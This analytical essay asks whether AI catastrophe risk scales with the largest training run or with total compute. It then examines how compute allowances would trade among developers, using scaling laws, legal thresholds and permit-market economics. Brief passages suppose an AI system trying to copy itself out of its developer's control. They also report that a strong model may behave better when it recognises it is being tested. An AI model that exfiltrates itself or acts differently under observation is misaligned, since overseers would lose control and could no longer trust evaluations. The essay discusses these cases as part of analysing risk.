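Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, make this calculation for laboratories that modify flu viruses. US records showed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories would have an 18% chance of at least one escape over ten years, compared with 2% for one laboratory. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing such research on bird flu as of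 2017, which would raise the ten-year chance to 24%.

Suppose each of ten one-unit AI runs has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. (Nobody knows the real figure.) The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If one developer bought all the allowances and used them for a single ten-unit run that was three times as risky as a small one, the chance would be 3%, so trading would cut the risk by more than two-thirds. Combining the runs is safer as long as the large run's risk stays below 9.6%. If its risk were 20%, trading would roughly double the danger.

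Treating each run as a separate chance of disaster is equivalent to using a harm function. If *p*(*c*) is the chance of disaster from a run of size *c*, setting *h*(*c*) = −ln(1 − *p*(*c*)) turns the product of the runs' chances of avoiding disaster into a sum. Total risk rises exactly when that sum rises, and for small risks *h* is almost equal to *p*. If every run is equally risky whatever its size, *h* is flat, which is an extreme version of the concave case. So people who worry about the number of runs and people who worry about the largest run disagree about how fast *p* grows with *c*.

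The laboratory figures are ambiguous in the same way. One laboratory that took over the work of ten would presumably need more staff and do more experiments, so its risk would probably be well above 0.2% a year. If the risk came from each experiment, merging the laboratories would reduce the total risk very little.

Independence is a strong assumption too. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies the formula to groups of AI systems that might each cause a disaster, but calls it a "naive model". A developer that caught one system making a competent attempt to copy itself out of the company's control would probably watch all similar systems more closely, so later attempts would be less likely to succeed. Other developers could also become more careful after one company's near miss. Ten runs would then carry less than a 9.6% risk.

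Shared flaws have a similar effect. If all ten developers used the same faulty training method, their runs might all fail or all succeed. In the extreme case, ten runs would carry the same 1% chance of disaster as one, so having fewer runs would offer no advantage. But *p* may be higher when many developers race one another.

A run's risk also has several parts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes five kinds of catastrophe that AI might cause, including an AI takeover, and treats them as largely independent, though it allows that they may be correlated. If each had a 0.2% chance of following from a given run, the run's total risk would be about 1%. These parts need not grow at the same rate. The risk that a model helps someone make a weapon might rise steeply with its abilities, while the risk of a security failure might depend more on how many companies have models to guard.

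In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar compare the security of a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) with that of several competing ones. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into and more money to spend on each. But it would also be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. They conclude that the overall effect on the chance of theft is unclear. In the model, merging the projects lowers *n* and may raise *p*.

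### The missing exponent

Two regulators could agree on every step so far and still disagree about the ten developers. A regulator who thinks *a* is 2 expects the sale to multiply harm by ten, while one who thinks it is 0.5 expects harm to fall by two-thirds. They need evidence about AI to settle the disagreement, because algebra can't determine the exponent.

Road engineers could use experiments to find the exponent that relates weight to road damage. In the late 1950s they sent loaded lorries round test loops in Illinois, measured the wear, and derived the fourth-power rule from the results. But no single exponent fits every road. A value of 2 seems to suit fatigue cracking better. The exponent can be as high as 9 on a road that can barely carry the load, and is roughly 1 on a road built for much heavier traffic.

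Nobody can run a comparable experiment with AI catastrophes, so evidence about the curve will be less direct. The road results also suggest that there may be no single exponent. A training run well within what existing safeguards can handle might add harm roughly in proportion to its size, while one near their limits might add far more than that. Still, a regulator who only has to decide whether to let compute go to the largest runs doesn't need a precise figure, as long as they know whether doubling a run's size more than doubles its expected harm.

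## Does AI risk follow the largest training run or the total compute in use?

Researchers have measured how a model's abilities grow with the size of its training run, but they cannot measure how harm does. Until about 2024, their results gave fairly good support to the view that risk follows the largest run. Later evidence is more mixed, partly because some of the best models of 2026 came from runs that were not especially large.

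### What a bigger run buys

A large language model begins its training with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In a 2020 paper from OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as compute rises, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data:

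*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)ᵏ

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, *C*₀ is a constant and *k* is about 0.05. Doubling compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and multiplying compute by ten cuts the loss by 11%. Later versions of this scaling law add a minimum loss that more compute cannot reduce.

These are steeply diminishing returns, so the scaling law does not by itself make harm convex. A run twice as large would do more than twice the harm only if a 3.4% fall in loss more than doubled the danger. That is possible, because a small fall in loss can greatly improve what a model can do. The second-largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the largest, trained with about 14 times as much compute, got 80% right.

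Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. An answer with one wrong digit counts as a failure, so steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden leap. But many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing too. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the attack 35% of the time, so a smooth improvement on each step more than triples the chance that the attack succeeds. The success rate levels off later, since a model that nearly always succeeds has little left to gain.

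If models' abilities grow with training compute, dangerous abilities will appear first in the model with the largest training run, but smaller models may soon catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. This suggests that a dangerous ability could spread within a year or so to computers that no permit system is likely to cover.

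### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute as a proxy for a model's ability. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

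*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of this approach, much of it practical. A developer can estimate a run's compute before the run starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Small firms mostly escape the rules because they cannot afford runs above the threshold. A company that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model, which is also likely to be less dangerous.

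Heim and Koessler regard compute as a crude proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for its risks, since some models above a threshold are harmless and some below it are not. They would therefore use a threshold only to select models for closer inspection, and base safeguards mostly on the results. Sara Hooker had warned, also in 2024, that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that better training methods weaken any fixed threshold, but think this may happen gradually enough for regulators to update the threshold.

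Their case for a filter only partly supports the claim that trading is dangerous. A filter is useful if most dangerous models are above the compute threshold. A regulator judging a trade would also need to know how harm changes with compute above and below the threshold, and the laws don't rely on any estimate of this. A run just over 10²⁶ FLOP triggers the same duties as one ten times as large.

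### Better models from smaller runs

Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In December 2026 he published the company's record of pretraining loss in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the article. Kaplan attributes recent growth in ability mainly to better algorithms.

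Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 therefore used less than a fifth of the compute that a competitor had used a year earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI had already used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

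*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. But Anthropic's statement applies only to "most" of its models, and a reply by Vladimir Nesov points out that the very largest may still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger models also still tend to be stronger when one company trains them at about the same time. The figures are therefore better evidence against comparing runs across companies and years by FLOP alone than against the idea that size matters.

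*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly methods improve. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single ability score for each of around 200 models, so that even models that took different tests are on the same scale. It then compares frontier models' scores with the compute used to train them, and estimates that each year developers needed about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same ability.

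At that rate, a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. In June 2026 Anthropic began recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

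The sixfold estimate is far from exact, because Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's ability, and developers can train models to do well on particular tests. The rate may also vary with the size of the run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Where real techniques behave like this, merging small runs into one gives more effective compute than the small runs had in total, which supports the largest-run view.

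The largest training run may still produce the most dangerous model if size is measured in effective compute, which is a run's FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. Heim and Koessler think effective compute would track risk better than plain FLOP, but it is much harder to measure. If harm rises with the square of effective compute and methods become six times as efficient in a year, a run using the same FLOP would do 36 times the harm a year later, even without any trade.

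### A sudden fall in loss

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

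If the 2020 scaling law applied to this code, lowering the loss by 0.156 from GPT-4.5's 0.876 would require about 50 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. After one year of that growth, another factor of ten would have to come from better data and methods. This calculation is very rough, because the exponent for OpenAI's code may differ from the one for ordinary text.

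In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied the research it had accumulated and finally used compute it already had. On this account, larger runs did cause some of the fall in loss, but outsiders cannot tell how much because developers usually keep their training compute secret. 机器之心 also notes that ability scores have not accelerated as much as the loss has. METR's analysis is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining suddenly improved, but it does not show whether the size of the run was responsible.

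### Compute spent after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902. On Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score.

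Whether compute used after pretraining counts as part of the largest run depends on the rule. In 2024, before large-scale reinforcement learning became common, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because later stages usually added about 1% to the compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. The introductory text of the EU's AI Act supports a broader count, which includes later stages and the compute used to generate artificial training data.

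o3 is also a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before it answers. Such models tend to do better when they can work for longer, so a user can improve the result by spending more compute on inference. A limit on training runs would not cover this extra compute.

Many copies of a model can also work together. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the equations of fluid flow that some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month. One agent would have needed a century to do as many hours of work. A model with half a trillion parameters needs about 10¹² FLOP to produce a token, which is a fragment of a word. The compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be enough for about 30,000 copies to each write 100 tokens a second for a year.

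### Four quantities

AI risk could depend on at least four quantities, so the choice between the largest run and total compute is too simple. These quantities are the compute used in the largest run, the compute one developer uses for all its research, the compute all developers together use for research, and the compute everyone uses to serve customers, called inference in deployment.

A developer uses much more compute for research and development than for its final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's research spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. That year, GPT-5 used a smaller final run than GPT-4.5.

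Epoch AI collected figures on how Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divided their compute spending between research and inference in 2025. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, so they are less certain than those for the Chinese companies, which published their accounts when they went public.

| Developer | Period in 2025 | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
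|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full year | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a similar pattern. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion, mostly for research, with less than a third for serving customers. At $3 per chip-hour and the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $210 million, less than 5% of Anthropic's research compute spending in those six months.

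Kaplan thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, but also suggests that a developer with no limit on its internal research could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Both claims can be true if compute matters mainly because developers need it for the experiments that make the final run efficient.

Estimates of world compute are rougher. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the total, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest was used for purposes including weaker language models, video generation and social media recommendation systems. It is unclear how much of that was research, so world research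 compute is probably the least well known of the four quantities.

If all 16 million sustained the speed assumed earlier, they could perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, about 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over four hours. An aggregate cap near current use would therefore barely limit the largest run.

### Matching harms to quantities

| Harm | Quantity it most plausibly follows | Does it behave like a uniformly mixed pollutant? | Evidence |
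|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over a new model | Largest run, adjusted for better methods | Probably not | Good on ability, thin on danger |
| Automated AI research | One developer's research compute, or the world's if discoveries spread | Only if discoveries spread quickly | Fairly good on progress, thin on harm |
| Misuse that needs rare expertise | Largest run at first, then access to models that have caught up | No | Fairly good |
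| Misuse in bulk, such as fraud | Inference | Roughly | Thin |
| Mass deployment | Inference | Partly | Thin |
| Job loss | Inference | Roughly | Thin |
| Energy use | All compute | Nearly | Strong |

**Loss of control.** The largest-run view is strongest here, because a more capable model could do more damage if it escaped its developer's control. It is less clear whether such a model is also more likely to try to escape. 机器之心 reports that in automated tests of four recent Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the model with the weakest pretraining to 2.67 for the one with the strongest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the strongest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. If larger models do turn out to behave better, a disaster could become less likely but more damaging as models grow,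 and expected harm could either rise or fall.

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for anyone to check each new model before it helps build the next. The danger would depend on a developer's total research compute, which limits how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can carry out. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of its research compute and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

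*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes slowing progress by limiting all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable, while exempting safety research and some product work. This suits the danger better than a limit on single runs. Whether companies could safely trade such limits depends largely on how well they keep their discoveries secret. If every discovery leaks within weeks, the pace of progress follows the world's total research compute, and it hardly matters which company holds the chips. But if discoveries stay secret, a trade that gives one company most of the research compute could let it pull far ahead of the others.

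Whether the risk of misuse follows the largest training run or total compute depends on the crime. A criminal who wants help building a biological weapon needs a sufficiently capable model, and a thousand weaker ones may be no use. That risk therefore follows the largest run until smaller models become capable enough. After that, a cap on data-centre compute would do little, because the criminal could use an ordinary computer. A swindler who sends ten times as many convincing messages will probably find more victims, so the harm from fraud grows with the amount of inference. The same amount of inference at two companies with similar models and safeguards would do about the same harm.

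The more widely people rely on AI, the more harm a model's failure can do. Heim and Koessler suggest that the number of users could supplement compute as an indicator of this risk. Total inference is a reasonable guide as long as people use a variety of models. If nearly everyone used the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once, and the harm would depend on how deployment was divided among models as well as on the total.

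Job loss is probably closer to the carbon case. A company that replaces its translators with AI causes about the same unemployment whichever developer supplies the model, provided the models are similarly good. But inference compute is an unreliable measure of how much work AI takes over. A better model may do a job with fewer FLOP than a worse one, or do a job that the worse one could not.

Energy use depends on total compute, because each FLOP takes electricity whether it is part of a giant training run or a chatbot's reply. The resulting carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere. But the energy needed per unit of compute changes as chips improve. OpenAI reported data-centre capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips imply that the power for each H100-equivalent fell from about 2 kilowatts to 1.1 over the same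 period. Local effects can also differ, since a data centre may strain one town's grid and not another's. A regulator concerned only with carbon would do better to cap carbon emissions directly, as the EU does for power stations.

A single kind of allowance for all compute would cover harms that depend on different quantities, and its holder could shift compute between the uses that cause them without buying more allowances. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppose it used 40% of them to serve customers, in line with its spending that year. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about a week to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If they could all work on one job, Anthropic could stop using them to serve customers for a week and instead complete a training run larger than most of those behind its 2026 models, with no change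 in its total compute.

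## Who would buy compute allowances?

Anthropic could move chips from its customers to a training run without buying anything. If allowances were for sale, compute could also move between companies, to whoever offered the most. The buyer in the two-factory example was the factory that found cutting pollution more expensive, whereas the buyer of compute would be the developer that expected to gain the most from another unit, and that developer may well already have a lot.

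### Four developers

Suppose four developers each receive allowances for three units of compute, so the cap is 12 units. A developer that uses *c* units gets *A* ln(*c*) billion dollars of value, where ln is the natural logarithm and *A* measures how much the developer has at stake. One more unit is worth about *A*/*c* billion dollars, so the more compute a developer has, the less it will pay for extra. The leading developer's *A* is 6, and the others' are 3, 2 and 1.

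Before trading, a little more compute is worth $2 billion per unit to the leader and $0.33 billion per unit to the smallest developer. Developers trade until it is worth the same to all of them, at a price of $1 billion per unit.

| Developer | *A* | Units before trade | Units after trade | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 6 | 3 | 6 | Pays $3 billion | $1.16 billion |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 3 | None | None |
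| Third | 2 | 3 | 2 | Receives $1 billion | $0.19 billion |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 1 | Receives $2 billion | $0.90 billion |

Everyone who trades benefits, and total compute stays at 12 units. But the leader's compute doubles, and whether that raises or lowers expected harm depends on how harm grows with the size of a run.

With this value function, each developer's share of the compute ends up equal to its share of the total *A*, so the leader gets half of whatever the regulator allows. If the regulator halved the cap to six units, the price would double and the leader would get three units, the same as it would have had under the original cap without trade.

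### When one buyer takes everything

All four developers stay in the market because compute has diminishing returns. As a developer's compute approaches zero, each remaining unit becomes extremely valuable, so no developer sells all of its allowances.

Increasing returns have the opposite effect. Suppose the four developers are identical and each gets *c*² billion dollars of value from *c* units. With three units each, they get $9 billion apiece. One developer with all 12 units would get $144 billion. It could pay each of the other three $20 billion for allowances worth $9 billion to each of them, and still have $84 billion left. Since the developers are identical, the buyer might be whichever raised the money first.

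Returns probably don't increase like this at every scale. More plausibly, a small amount of compute is nearly worthless because it can't produce a model anyone would pay for, and returns diminish once a developer has enough. If a saleable model took four units, none of the four developers could make one with its original three. Trade would be very valuable to them, but 12 units could support at most three developers, so at least one would have to leave the business.

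### Why leading developers might bid more

Training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's users at around one billion. If extra training let a company earn $5 more per user each year, a company with a billion users would gain $5 billion a year, and one with ten million would gain $50 million. Both would need the same amount of training compute, so the larger company could pay up to 100 times as much for it. This argument is weaker for inference, because the compute needed for inference increases with the number of users.

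Better algorithms have a less obvious effect. A developer whose methods are twice as efficient gets twice as much out of each allowance, but it also has less need for another one. With a logarithmic value function, these effects cancel out exactly:

*A* ln(2*c*) = *A* ln(2) + *A* ln(*c*)

If value grows with the logarithm of compute, *c*, doubling a developer's efficiency adds the same value whatever *c* is, so it doesn't change what the developer would pay for the next unit. If returns diminish more slowly than the logarithm, efficient developers bid more. For example, if value is √*c*, doubling efficiency makes the next unit worth 41% more. If returns diminish faster than the logarithm, efficient developers bid less and tend to become sellers.

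A developer may also profit from being ahead of its competitors. Suppose two developers have five units of compute each, and customers will spend an extra $10 billion with whichever has the better model. If one more unit is enough to win, either developer would pay up to $10 billion for it, even if it improves the model only slightly. The commercial value of a small lead can therefore stay high even when the technical returns to compute diminish steeply.

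### The case that efficient small firms would sell

Bornstein and Bedi also expect small firms to sell allowances, but they think this would make the industry more competitive. Their scheme would cover inference but not training. A company that used 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark would receive enough free allowances to cover 25% more FLOP than it used before. It could sell the surplus to less efficient companies, and a start-up could use the money to survive or expand.

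They model a company that chooses how much compute, *x*, to use. Without regulation, it maximises

*u*(*x*) = −*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax*

The term *x*⁻ᵏ stands for the model's loss, which falls as compute rises, and *a* is the cost of each unit of compute. The company's best choice is

*x*\* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

In the trading scheme, the company has allowances for *F* units and sells *y* of them at price *b*, or buys if *y* is negative. It now maximises

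*u*(*x*, *y*) = −*x*⁻ᵏ − *ax* + *by*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ *F*

The solution is

*x*\* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) and *y*\* = *F* − *x*\*

The company now gives up the chance to sell an allowance for each unit of compute it uses, so it uses less. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, its compute falls from 10 units to 7.1. If it had allowances for 10 units, it would sell the unused 2.9.

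The algebra is correct, but Bornstein and Bedi treat the allowance price as fixed and don't require purchases to equal sales. If every company were like the one above, they would all want to sell 2.9 units and none would want to buy, so the price would fall to zero and each would go back to using 10 units. If each company had allowances for only eight units, the price would settle at about 0.0056 and each would use eight. So the reduction has to come from a cap below what companies would otherwise use.

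Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies "provably use fewer FLOPs" under their trading scheme than they would with no regulation. The leader in the four-developer example also uses less compute than it would without a cap, but twice as much as it would under the same cap without trade.

Their function also assumes that every company loses the same amount from having a worse model. We can relax this assumption by multiplying *x*⁻ᵏ by a weight for how much each company has at stake. A company with 100 times another's weight uses 10 times as much compute when *k* is 1, and about 80 times as much when *k* is 0.05, roughly the exponent in the 2020 scaling law. With an exponent this small, the function behaves almost like *A* ln(*c*), and compute goes to the companies with the most at stake, as it did with the four developers.

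In this function, the loss becomes infinite as compute approaches zero, so no company in the model would sell its whole allowance and leave. Returns also diminish faster than under a logarithmic function, so more efficient companies want less compute. This effect is small at realistic exponents. Doubling a company's efficiency cuts the compute it wants by 29% if *k* is 1, but by 3% if *k* is 0.05.

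The function may not suit inference, because it comes from research on how models improve with training. A company that serves twice as many customers needs about twice as much inference and earns about twice as much money. Returns on compute might hardly diminish until the company runs out of customers. If so, allowances would go to the companies that earn the most per unit of compute.

Efficient companies are not necessarily small. Bornstein and Bedi's examples include DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost while US export controls restricted its access to chips, and Google, which cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A growing start-up might also have to buy allowances. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU bases free allocation on a two-year average of past output, with some adjustments. Under that rule, a company that doubles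 its compute every year would receive allowances based on only 37.5% of its current use, so it would need to be nearly three times as efficient as the benchmark to avoid buying more.

Bornstein and Bedi are right that small firms can profit from selling. The fourth developer gained $0.9 billion but ended up with a third of its original compute. Under their scheme, it could spend the money on training, which needs no allowances. The leader could also spend money on training, and might do larger training runs on chips it could no longer use to serve customers.

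### Would smaller developers catch up?

A more general argument against concentration is that extra compute eventually gives little advantage. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that diminishing returns will bring models trained on small budgets close to the best models in capability.

The 2020 scaling law illustrates how this could happen. A developer with ten times as much compute as a competitor has an 11% lower loss. If both multiply their compute by ten, the percentage stays the same, but the absolute gap between their losses shrinks by 11%. Under a fixed cap, total compute would no longer grow, so the gap would shrink mainly through better methods. If every developer's methods became six times as efficient each year, the gap would shrink by about 9% a year. That is slow, and models with slightly different losses can still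 differ greatly in what they can do.

Actual models provide stronger evidence of catching up. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them, had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, slightly further than in October 2025. Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months in December 2026, when a Chinese model led the open-weight field. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, although they can also rent chips abroad. A shortage of compute seems to have set them back by months rather than years. Some of their progress may depend on the leaders' ideas, in which case they might catch up more slowly if the leaders spent less.

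A lead is worth less when competitors catch up quickly. If it is worth $3 billion a month, it is worth $12 billion over four months but only $6 billion over two. Small developers might still sell their allowances, however. If they can stay competitive with little compute, they lose little by selling some of their allowances and may accept a lower price. Diminishing returns could therefore narrow the gap between models while the leader still bought allowances from smaller developers.

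### Buying to control the market

We have assumed so far that developers take the price of allowances as given. Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) analyses a permit market in which one firm is large enough to affect the price. A small firm buys permits until another is worth no more to it than the price. A large buyer knows that each extra purchase raises the price of all the permits it buys, so it stops sooner.

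In the four-developer example, a leader that used its market power this way would stop at 5.2 units instead of six. The price would be $0.88 billion instead of $1 billion, and concentration would be slightly lower.

The effect reverses if the leader starts with more than it needs. Suppose the regulator bases allowances on past use and gives the leader nine units and the other firms one each. The leader would sell some of its units but hold back others to keep the price up, and would end with 7.3. In a competitive market, it would end with six under either allocation. Hahn (1981) proved that a market with one dominant firm reaches the lowest total cost only if that firm receives exactly as many permits as it will use. The usual rule that the initial allocation has little effect on who uses the permits therefore fails when one firm can move the price.

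Banking, or saving permits for later use, makes it harder for a large buyer to hold the price down, as Montero (2009) explains in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*. If the large buyer delays its purchases, other firms expect the price to rise and hold on to their permits, so the price barely falls. In a numerical example, a large buyer that began with none of the saved permits lowered the opening price by about 4%, while a large seller that began with all of them raised it by 55%. If a compute market allowed banking, a leader that needed to buy allowances would have little reason to delay, but one that received a generous allocation could still keep compute from the others.

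A firm may also want permits because its competitors need them. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) studies a dominant firm that sells the same product as its smaller competitors. Making permits scarce raises the competitors' costs, so the dominant firm has a reason to buy more permits, or sell fewer, than in Hahn's model. Montero doubts that this would noticeably change trading patterns. In his numerical example, the extra incentive disappears, partly because the dominant firm also cuts its own output to raise the product's price and so needs fewer permits.

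One firm can sometimes profit by buying every permit. Suppose two identical developers each earn $4 billion a year in competition, and either could earn $9 billion as a monopolist. One could pay the other $4.5 billion a year for its allowances, and both would be better off, but their customers would pay higher prices. *Tradable Emission Rights and Strategic Interaction* (von der Fehr, 1993) shows that the firms' total profits are highest when one firm holds every permit, if their products are interchangeable, one firm can produce the total output at least as cheaply as two, and no firm can operate profitably without permits.

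Compute meets the last condition better than most pollutants do. A factory can often install a filter instead of buying permits, but no developer can train a model without compute. It is less certain that compute meets the other conditions, since models differ and some customers prefer one to another. If one developer did buy every allowance, it would be harder to challenge than an ordinary monopolist, because a new company would have to get its allowances from it. Competition law might prevent such a purchase, but only if regulators noticed it and were willing to act.

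There is only modest evidence that firms have manipulated existing permit markets. Montero reports that four firms received 43% of the US sulphur allowances for 1995 to 1999, yet studies found no sign that they had distorted the market. In California, electricity generators seem to have used high prices for nitrogen oxide permits to justify charging more for power. The sulphur result is only partly reassuring for compute, because power companies in different regions often do not compete for the same customers. Frontier developers sell similar services worldwide, so they have more to gain from holding one another back.

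### Who buys compute today

Companies already rent compute to one another, even without a cap. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent much of it out, so the owner is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use.

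| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent company |
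| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent company |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years. The company has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This fits the prediction that leading AI companies will pay for more compute. But much of the money comes from investors, so the spending reflects AI's expected earnings as well as its current ones.

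Exchanges are also trying to launch compute futures, which would let companies protect themselves against changes in rental prices. In August 2026, CME Group (2026) announced two contracts that would track the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. It hoped to launch them on 5 October, but The Information reported that it would not have regulatory approval in time (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). On 23 October, CME was still waiting for approval (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). In mid-November, two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were seeking approval for their own contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

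Each CME futures contract would cover 730 chip-hours and settle in cash, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. A company that bought one at $3 an hour would receive $730 if the rent rose to $4 and pay $730 if it fell to $2, but it would never receive any compute. The futures could help a small developer plan its spending, but they wouldn't show who would end up with the chips under a cap.

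Leases between competing developers are more informative. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, although it has its own frontier developer, SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI probably used the least compute of the five developers in the table, so this compute is moving from a smaller user to larger ones, as it did in the four-developer example. Google also rents compute to Anthropic, a competitor of Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. If Google mainly wanted to shut out its competitors, it would presumably have refused to rent to Anthropic.

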